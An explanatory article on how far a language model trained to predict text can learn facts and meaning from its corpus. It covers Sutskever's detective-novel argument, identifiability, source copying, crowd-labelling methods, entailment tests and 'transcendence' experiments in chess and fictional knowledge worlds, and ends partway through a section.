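# When the training corpus does not contain the answer a text predictor must learn

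## What a text predictor learns, and why prediction is said to require understanding

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks. Their developers first train them only on this task, using an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, called the training corpus. A model at this stage is a text predictor. Nobody marks the sentences in the corpus as true or false, but many researchers think that a good enough predictor has to learn a great deal about the world that produced the writing. That claim is plausible for a corpus of accurate, candid reports, but it needs more care when the writers were mistaken or had something to sell, or when nobody wrote down the fact in question.

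The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model predicting the next token after "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" smaller probabilities. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

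A model can learn varied things this way. Jurafsky and Martin point out that sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2" can teach some arithmetic, and that a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own* can teach a fact about Virginia Woolf. Many sentences beginning "The professor said that he" can teach an association between professors and men. This association reflects how people write rather than a fact about professors, but the training procedure treats all three alike.

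### What the training score measures

At each position in the corpus, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the next word is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the penalty is about 2.53. The average penalty across all positions is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it.

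Two lines of mathematics show where the loss bottoms out. Write *p*(*x*) for how often token *x* really follows a given context in this kind of text, and *q*(*x*) for the probability the model assigns to it. Then:

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 0, \quad \text{with equality only when } q = p$$

H(*p*) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor, and no model can change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's, so the loss is lowest when the two sets are equal. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, uses the same identity to explain why prediction training tends to give well-calibrated probabilities. However, these probabilities are calibrated to frequencies in the training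 data, and the calibration carries over to the task only if the data represent the task.

In that derivation, the predictor's target is what people would write, whether or not it is true. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but 70 of every 100 pages that give the year put it at 1931, and nothing in the surrounding words distinguishes the correct pages from the wrong ones. A predictor that puts 70% on 1931 and 30% on 1932 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A predictor that puts 99% on 1932 has an average loss of 3.23, more than five times as much.

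Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that exactly matched an error-free corpus would produce no errors. They add that real corpora inevitably contain "errors and half-truths", which an exact match would reproduce.

### Sutskever's detective novel

The best-known argument that prediction nonetheless leads to understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever replied, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He accepted that the model learns statistics, but argued that they are statistics of text written by people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write. In his view, a system that compresses the text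 well enough would have to infer those thoughts, feelings and ideas.

Sutskever had given a more concrete version earlier that month to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, in a conversation that Alan D. Thompson transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the criminal is", and the model has to predict the next word. English grammar narrows that word down to a name, but a reader has to have followed the plot to do better than spreading the probability over all the suspects.

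Sutskever had used the same example the year before, on Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), with a caveat that later retellings tend to omit. He called understanding a nebulous concept. Accuracy at guessing the next word, however, is easy to measure, so researchers can improve it directly and hope that understanding improves too.

According to this argument, a lower loss requires probabilities closer to those of the text, and those probabilities depend on facts that the model does not receive as data, such as who committed the murder. Beyond some level of accuracy, the practical way to get the probabilities right is to work out the facts, so a very good predictor has worked them out.

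Facts of this kind, which influence the text without being given to the learner, are called latent facts. The argument depends on the latent fact affecting the text. The novel is an unusually favorable case because the culprit's identity affects the text in two ways. The author planted the clues with the culprit in mind, and then printed the culprit's name where the loss would score it.

There is evidence that the mechanism works when the premise holds. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews (82 million of them, according to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis). Inside the network he found a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do so. Angry customers choose different words from happy ones, so tracking the mood lowered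 the loss.

Sutskever's other example was colour. He told Huang that text-only models place red closer to orange than to blue, even without being trained on images, because visual facts gradually affect how people write. He called the choice between text and images an "exchange rate" and declined to draw a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach. That seems right for colours, which people often write about, but it gives no reason to expect a model to learn from text a fact that never influenced anyone's choice of words.

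The example of the novel does not support the stronger claim that the most probable next word is the true one. If the detective is a fool who accuses the wrong person, the next word is the wrong name, and a predictor gets the lowest loss by putting its probability on that name. The predictor may well need to model the plot, the detective's vanity and even the real culprit, so the example still supports the claim that prediction requires understanding.

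### Predicting an author and imitating one

In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued against the natural assumption that a model of text written by people can be no cleverer than people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and to consider whether the difficulty of that task is limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

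His neatest counterexample is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A predictor that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring is harder than multiplying, and for large enough primes it is far beyond any known model. An imitator would have an easier job, because it could choose its own primes, multiply them, and produce an entry that looks just like the others, while the predictor has to assign high probability to the primes in this particular entry.

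The same gap exists in less artificial text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have foreseen. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting it. An actress can know someone well enough to play them, including their mistakes, without being prone to those mistakes herself.

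The post also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human, and readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that being a human has no upper limit either, since a cleverer person would do better at it. How the two tasks compare depends on how well each has to be done. The more modest claim that human-level ability is not enough to predict human text perfectly holds up, so improvements past that level still reduce the loss. A given network may not achieve them, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT models would not factor large numbers.

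His argument removes a supposed limit on how skilled a predictor can become, but it does not change what the predictor is trained to do. A predictor that is very good at foreseeing human mistakes will reproduce them if it simply continues the text.

### Sutton's reply

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), rejects the argument at a much earlier step. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text must require a model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models mimic people, and that the people are the ones who have a model of the world. He said the models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", but not what will happen.

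The underlying issue is ground truth, because a text predictor checks its output only against more text, whereas someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it occurs. Patel answered that next-token prediction is also a prediction, and that the model adjusts when the outcome is surprising. Sutton replied that the next token is something for the model to say, not the world's response to the model's actions.

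Sutton separates speech from events too sharply. Much text records events, so predicting an honest match report partly involves predicting the match. Radford's review network also shows that learning to imitate text can produce a model of what lies behind the words. But the cross-entropy calculation supports Sutton's point about ground truth. If the match report is wrong, the training procedure cannot detect the error and will push the model towards the report.

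### How a corpus can fail

Text and world come apart in three ways, and they do different kinds of damage to Sutskever's premise.

A corpus can be unreliable because the people who wrote it meant to report the facts but got them wrong, as with the date of the bridge or common misconceptions. It usually still contains some evidence of the truth, because some writers got it right and the others' mistakes have causes of their own.

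A corpus can contain strategic text, whose author chose the content for its effect on readers and not only to report a belief. For example, someone selling a used car might describe it as carefully maintained whatever the state of the brakes. The seller may know the car's true condition, and that knowledge influences the advertisement, but the wish to make a sale shapes how.

A corpus can also lack the answer entirely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which its lead author, Adam Kalai, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The paper discloses only that the real date is in the autumn. Most people's birthdays have had almost no effect on public text, and Sutskever's argument does not apply to a fact that has had no effect at all.

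### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes about whether language models "know" something often run together three separate questions. The bridge can illustrate all of them.

Whether the corpus determines the answer depends only on the text, not on the model trained on it. If the text would have been exactly the same whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, no learner could recover the year from it, however large the network. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) derive a limit of this sort in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, for what speakers mean as opposed to what they literally say. But if the corpus includes the county engineer's records, and they show signs of a careful source, a good enough reader may be able to work out the answer.

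Even if the corpus settles the year, the network may never learn to represent it, because the incentive can be very small. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with six equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit with certainty reduces the loss on one token by about 1.8 units, or 0.000018 per token averaged over the book. Other improvements may be easier to learn. The training task also doesn't reveal what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though people don't think about reproduction when they do sums. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a model as "just" a predictor, but it isn't evidence that the model represents any particular fact, which has to be checked by examining the model.

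A model may work out a fact and still not state it in its answers. A network might have worked out that the bridge opened in 1932 and use this to predict the engineer's records correctly. Given the opening of a careless travel page, the same network would put most of its probability on 1931, which is a good prediction because such pages give that year.

If the training corpus does not contain enough information to settle a question, a model trained on that corpus alone can answer correctly only by luck. Even when the corpus does contain enough, the model may never work out the answer, or may work it out but not give it when asked. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these happened.

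### Training after prediction

Current chatbots are not pure predictors, because developers train them in two further stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually choose which of two responses they prefer, and developers then train the model, often by reinforcement learning, to produce the kind of response people preferred. In 2023 Sutskever told Huang that this later training communicates what people want the model to be, including truthful, and does not teach it new knowledge.

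Reinforcement learning has since taken on a much larger role. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever repeated reports that AI companies now use more computing power for it than for prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model works through a problem, often at great length, and then receives a grade for its solution. When the grade depends on a correct mathematical proof, the model gets some of the ground truth that Sutton found missing. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case, because facts about the physical world have to be learned from their consequences.

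A finished system may also have learned from graded attempts, images or human ratings, so a limit on what prediction can recover from text does not necessarily limit the system. Ratings have a weakness too, because they record what the raters preferred, which may not be correct. The New Atlantis reports that GPT-4 scored 90% on an Advanced Placement microeconomics test before its training on human feedback and 77% after it, although the two versions did about equally well across a wider set of tests.

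## When text determines the facts behind it

Sutskever's argument works only for facts that affect the text. More precisely, the latent fact must be identifiable, which in statistics means that no two values of it would produce the same distribution of text. The bridge's opening year is not identifiable if the web would read the same for two possible years. Collecting more pages would not help, because the extra pages would also be the same for both years.

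Bayes' rule shows why. Let *X* be a claim and *D* all the text that a learner has read. Then:

$$\frac{P(X\mid D)}{P(\text{not }X\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid X)}{P(D\mid \text{not }X)}\times\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}$$

The left side is the odds of *X* after reading the text, and the last factor is the odds before. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this text if *X* is true divided by its probability if *X* is false. Text can change the odds only through this ratio. If every possible *D* is equally probable whether *X* is true or false, the ratio is always 1 and the learner's odds don't change.

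### Five authors who agree

Suppose five authors all assert *X*. A reader initially gives *X* a probability of 0.5 and knows that each author is right with probability 0.7. How much the reader should change that probability after reading all five depends on why the authors agree.

If the authors err independently, each assertion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The five ratios multiply to about 69, so *X* has a probability of about 0.986. If all five copied one source, the copies would exist whether or not the source was right, so the ratio counts only once and *X* has a probability of 0.7. If the authors would have asserted *X* whether or not it was true, perhaps because they had a motive, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

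In the independent case, the probability that a sixth author of the same kind as the other five also asserts *X* is 0.986 × 0.7 + 0.014 × 0.3, or about 0.69. In the other two cases, the probability is 1.

| Why the five agree | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *X* | Probability that the sixth author asserts *X* | Average loss on the sixth author's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 69 | 0.986 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
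| All copied one source | 2.33 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Would assert *X* regardless | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A predictor can therefore be most confident about the text when it has the least information about the underlying fact. Low loss on a claim is not evidence that the model has learned whether the claim is true.

The gap widens with more text. Suppose 100 independent authors write about *X*, and 70 assert it while 30 deny it. The odds in favor of *X* are then (7/3)<sup>40</sup>, about 500 trillion to one, although the next author's claim is still only 70% predictable. A million copies of a single source that asserts *X* leave the probability of *X* at 0.7. The source is more likely to assert *X* if *X* is true, but all its copies together count as one observation, and settling the question takes many independent ones.

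A reader usually doesn't know which of the three explanations is right, but unanimity is evidence about that too. Five independent authors would all assert *X* only about 8.5% of the time, copyists would do so half the time, and authors with a fixed script would always do so. A reader who initially thought the three explanations equally likely should therefore consider copying and a fixed script more likely than independence, and give *X* a probability of only about 0.59.

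Training gives a network no reason to care about the difference. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that a model can drop any feature of the past that doesn't change the next-token probabilities, at no cost in loss on that token. Dropping a feature that does change them costs exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence that results. Once a predictor has recognized a crowd of copyists, the truth of *X* is a feature it can drop. (The result concerns one token at a time, so a fact that is useless for this token may still matter for a later one.)

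### The mirror problem

The figure of 0.986 depended on the reader knowing that the authors are right 70% of the time. Without that knowledge, the reader can't use the text to distinguish a world where *X* is true and authors are right 70% of the time from one where *X* is false and authors are right 30% of the time, because 70% of authors assert *X* in both.

Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, describe the general version for yes-or-no questions that paid workers answer online. If the correct answer to every question were reversed, and each worker's chance of being right became their chance of being wrong, the distribution of the workers' answers would not change.

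A reader who finds accuracies of 70% and 30% equally plausible learns nothing about *X* from the five authors. A reader who is 90% sure that the authors are 70% accurate should give *X* a probability of about 0.89 after five assertions, but more authors can't raise it above 0.9, because their agreement can't remove the doubt about their accuracy.

Researchers break the tie with an assumption. Some assume that the workers' average accuracy exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Shah and colleagues object that some questions are too hard for any of the workers, and instead assume that nobody does worse than chance on any question. They justify this by observing that online workers at worst answer randomly. Their assumption is reasonable for paid labelling but riskier for the web, because the typical author does worse than chance on questions where a misconception is popular.

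If authors are equally accurate on many questions, the two mirrored solutions disagree about every answer, so knowing one answer from another source is also enough in principle to rule one of them out. Prediction training can't rule out either one, because both give the text the same probabilities and so have the same loss. The same difficulty arises in getting a model to report what it knows.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

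Once the direction is settled, we can infer a lot without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which observers make mistakes and nobody has the "true" response. Their method starts with a guess at the true responses and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to weight the observers and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

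For example, three radiologists read the same scans, half of which show a fracture, and each radiologist misses a fracture as often as they report one that isn't there. A radiologist who is right with probability *p* has an edge, defined as 2*p* − 1, so coin flipping has an edge of 0 and perfect reading an edge of 1. If the errors are independent, the product of two radiologists' edges equals twice their rate of agreement, minus 1.

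Suppose A and B agree on 74% of scans, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of A's edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Taking the positive root, A's edge is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without using the correct diagnoses. Because of the mirror problem, the negative roots fit the agreement rates equally well, and they give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

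With two radiologists, there would be one rate of agreement and two unknown edges. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, a paper on medical observers, makes the more general point that two independent observers are not enough to estimate error rates, but three or more are.

The method also handles questions with more than two possible answers. It describes each observer, or annotator, by a table of the probabilities that they give each answer to each kind of item. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that agreement between pairs of annotators can determine these tables, up to a reordering of the labels. One sufficient condition is that a well-trained annotator, whose identity need not be known, has labeled some items in common with each of the others.

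All of this assumes that the annotators' answers are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues call the assumption debatable, though useful in practice, and copying seriously violates it. Suppose the three radiologists are each right 70% of the time, but B simply copies A. Their agreement rates are 100%, 58% and 58%, and the calculation above now gives an accuracy of 100% for A and B but 58% for C, who is just as accurate and worked independently.

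Researchers on truth discovery, the task of finding correct values in conflicting databases, therefore try to detect copying. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava examined how dependence between sources affects this task. Their *Data Fusion* (2013) considers large collections in which some sources may copy from others. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues report that copying is common in online databases and that allowing for it significantly improves the results.

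Shared mistakes are the best clue that one source copied another. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten equally likely wrong ones, and two websites are each right 70% of the time. If the sites are independent, they give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time, but if one copies the other, they do so 30% of the time. Shared right answers are much weaker evidence of copying, since they occur 49% of the time if the sites are independent and 70% if one copies the other. A program can't identify mistakes without some estimate of the truth, so it has to estimate the truth and the copying together.

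A training corpus has the structure these methods need wherever the same authors or websites write about many of the same questions. The original example lacks this structure because each author made a single claim, so there is nothing to compare.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic doubt about whether text can determine what words mean at all. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns. Eventually it predicts one islander's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take his place.

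The octopus handles small talk well enough. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the strings themselves) cannot learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between language and something outside it.

Christopher Potts and Julian Michael replied the same year. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recounts the reply that people try to be truthful and informative, so the sentences they put together carry evidence about meaning. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which repeats it. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. A model that predicts such pairs well may need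 some grasp of which sentences contradict or repeat each other.

The octopus story combines two difficulties. The first is a shortage of text. Two castaways may never have discussed bears, but a corpus the size of the web contains plenty about fending them off. The second is a version of the mirror problem, which more text does not solve. If the world were mirrored and the words "left" and "right" were swapped, people would write exactly the same things, so the text alone cannot determine which side "left" refers to.

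But that swap doesn't change the relations between sentences. "The shop is on the left" still rules out "the shop is on the right", whichever side each word refers to. So text might still determine a good deal of meaning, and the most thoroughly studied part of it is entailment.

### Extracting entailment from text

A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every state of the world where *x* is true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove that one can determine entailment from the probabilities of texts. They begin with unrealistically simple speakers, who pick at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when the text *xy* is as probable as the text *xx*.

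Suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two, and can say only "no cats", "at least one" or "at least two". A speaker who believes he has two cats can choose between two true sentences, while the others have only one each. "At least two, at least one" has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and so does "at least two, at least two". This match shows that "at least two" entails "at least one". But "at least one, at least two" has probability 1/12 and "at least one, at least one" has probability 5/12, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

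Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore uses what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative. A speaker with beliefs *w* produces a text *z* with probability

$$p(z\mid w)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z;w)-c(z)\big)$$

where *I* is the information about *w* that the text gives a listener, *c* is the cost of producing the text, and α sets how much the information matters. The model never sees *w*, only texts from speakers with many different beliefs. Writing • for the end of a text, the test is that *x* entails *y* when

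$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\bullet)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\bullet)}$$

The right side compares saying *y* twice with saying it once and stopping. The second *y* is redundant, so this ratio measures how often speakers produce *y* when it adds nothing. If *y* is just as rare after *x*, then *x* already conveyed it.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The model's probabilities match those of the text exactly.
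- Speakers write what they believe, though their beliefs may be false. The test can therefore recover what follows from a sentence but not whether the sentence is true.
- Speakers balance information against cost as in the formula, and the cost of a text is the sum of the costs of its sentences.
- Listeners absorb every sentence fully the first time, so repetition never helps them.
- Every possible state of belief occurs among the speakers with some probability, and every sentence is true in at least one such state.

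The published theorem also included the converse, that a match always means entailment. An erratum corrected this, because rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

Even with perfectly Gricean speakers, the test needs a lot of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences with about 10<sup>10</sup> training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need around ten million corpora of that size. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but the test uses the probability of saying *y* twice in a row. People rarely do that, so training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate. In an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, the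 test distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance.

Their most general result is the identifiability condition itself. A relation of meaning between sentences can be recovered from text probabilities if and only if any two candidate systems of meaning that disagree about the relation assign different probabilities to some text. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation. The theorem treats two systems as equivalent if they agree on the relation, so it avoids the problem with "left" and "right" without solving it.

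### The test on real text

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues tried the test on natural sentences, using probabilities from models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing or not, from four standard datasets, and calculated

$$\log p(xy)-\log p(x\,\bullet)-\log p(yy)+\log p(y\,\bullet)$$

According to the theory, this score should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for others. It distinguished the two groups well above chance, and better models did so more accurately, but contrary to the theory, entailed pairs scored higher. People seemed more likely to write a sentence when the previous one already implied it.

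The reversal also appeared in specially built sentences with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", but sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original theory, as did most sentences with numbers.

To find out why, the researchers looked for redundancy in real writing by checking whether five consecutive sentences entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% of samples from Wikipedia, 0.5% from Yelp reviews and 1.88% from a collection of news articles. On conservative assumptions, a Gricean speaker would write such an entailed sentence less than once in 20,000 sentences. About 44% of the real cases were repetitions, often for emphasis, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer explained at length what was wrong with a restaurant's oysters, then concluded that they were disappointing.

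Perhaps writers repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. The researchers derived a version of the test that cancels out this kind of repetition, and it still worked only in reverse. They prefer an explanation based on conclusions, in which *y* takes less effort to process after *x*. If the effort falls enough, entailed sentences become more likely. Consistent with this, adding irrelevant sentences to the premise lowered the scores in all the largest models. The account is incomplete because it doesn't properly predict in which direction the test will work for each construction, and the models may simply misestimate the probability of repeated sentences.

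The experiment is good evidence that text carries information about entailment and that models pick some of it up. It also shows that the test depends heavily on what is assumed about the speaker. If the assumption about redundancy is wrong, the test gives systematically wrong answers, and the researchers could tell which direction was correct only because people had labelled the pairs.

### Identifiability theorems for next-token prediction

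A newer group of theorems concerns what a trained network represents internally. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts *c*, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context *x* and the next token *y*:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

They prove that the network's internal vector for the context, *f*(*x*), is then approximately

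$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]+b$$

where *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* a constant. In other words, the network holds the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context, mixed together linearly. This would explain why researchers can often read a concept off a network with a simple linear classifier.

The theorem assumes that the network has learned the true next-token probabilities. The equation above also implies that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. Two further technical conditions are that the tokens are sufficiently varied and that any single token shifts the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The most important condition here is that the text almost determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues correctly say that this need not hold exactly, but their approximation becomes accurate only as the remaining uncertainty goes to zero. *Concept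 Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, directly assumes that the uncertainty about the concepts given the context is close to zero.

So these theorems mostly describe how a network stores what the text already determines, and don't show that the text determines any particular fact. In the five-author example, the truth of *X* fails the condition if the authors copied one source, or if they would have asserted *X* whether or not it was true. The concepts are also whatever generated the text. For the bridge, that means the year each author believed, and the real year matters only as far as it influenced those beliefs.

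Recovering the concepts from the mixture requires a further assumption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that many decompositions fit the same internal vectors, and they choose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one context. Hong proves a related result, that multiplying the vectors by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the network's output layer leaves every token probability unchanged.

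*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) contains a theorem about concepts arranged in a hierarchy. If two versions of the hierarchy meet certain conditions and produce the same distribution of text, they agree on every concept up to a relabelling of its values. Relabelling is harmless when the values are topics, because a person can read the texts and see which topic each value represents. But when the values are "true" and "false", the theorem does not determine which is which.

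## Independent errors and models that outperform their sources

Dawid and Skene's method can extract better answers from a group of observers than any one of them would give. A language model doesn't run such a procedure, and if it matches its corpus perfectly, it will repeat the authors' mistakes as often as they made them. But a model can sometimes answer better than anyone who wrote its training text, depending on how people draw answers from it and how the authors' mistakes are distributed.

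### Why plain imitation is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a definition. Suppose *k* experts produced the training data, where an "expert" is anyone whose output is in the data, however weak. Write *f<sub>i</sub>* for the probabilities with which expert *i* gives each possible answer, and *R*(*f*) for the average reward those answers earn on a test. The reward might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model, *f̂*, transcends its sources if

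$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Now assume that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The model's probabilities then equal those of the data, which are the average of the experts' probabilities. Average reward is linear in those probabilities, so

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This model only reaches the experts' average skill, so it can't beat the best expert. A bigger network or more data would not change that.

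### Low temperature as a vote

The proof covers a model that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Developers often use low-temperature sampling instead, which favors the most probable answers. The usual method raises each probability *q*(*y*) to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_\tau(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

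At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the most probable answer takes all the probability.

Imagine two chess players in a position with one winning move. Each finds it 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first player loses the queen and the second loses a rook. A model that imitates both gives the winning move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. At temperature 1, it plays the winning move 40% of the time, just like the players. It does so 47% of the time at temperature 0.5, 90% at 0.1, and almost always near 0.

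This works as a vote in which each player divides one vote among the moves, training adds up the votes, and sampling at a temperature near 0 selects the move with the most. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does. The result even applies to a single expert who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, because the random picks never outnumber the right ones.

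### The chess experiment

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small networks of 50 million parameters to predict game records one character at a time. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

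At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. The first was almost 500 points above the best player in its data. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass that ceiling.

The gains came mostly from a few positions. For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and different players make different blunders.

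Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because a 1500-rated player isn't just a noisy version of a 2000-rated one, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. They also found that moves varied less in the data with the higher ceilings. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times. Most middlegame positions are unique, so the data contain no other players' moves for them, and the network has to generalize from similar positions.

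A rating of 1500 is also well within human ability. The researchers say that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### A hundred experts who know a fifth of the facts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every one of its sources. In skill denoising, the model in effect takes a vote among them. In skill selection, it benefits because authors write more about the subjects they know. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single author knew all of.

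To test all three, the researchers built a fictional world. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones. The result had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Each simulated expert received its own partly corrupted version of this world. A corrupted fact had one of its entities swapped for another of the same type, such as one place for another. The researchers then generated paragraphs from each expert's version and trained language models on them.

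In the denoising test, each expert knew the same share of the facts and made mistakes independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled in proportion to its probabilities, its accuracy stayed near 20%, as the proof above predicts.

A crowd of 100 experts who are each wrong 80% of the time can still be very useful, because about 20 of them agree on the right answer while the other 80 scatter across many wrong ones. If the questions had only two possible answers, the majority of these experts would be wrong almost every time. So the experts' errors must not only be independent, but the experts must also choose the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

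### Authors who write about what they know

Skill selection drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts *a* and *b*, write *g*(*a*|*x*) for the probability that *a* wrote the answer to question *x*, and *r<sub>x</sub>* for the expected reward on that question. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that samples proportionally can beat both experts only if

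$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

In other words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where they are the better of the two.

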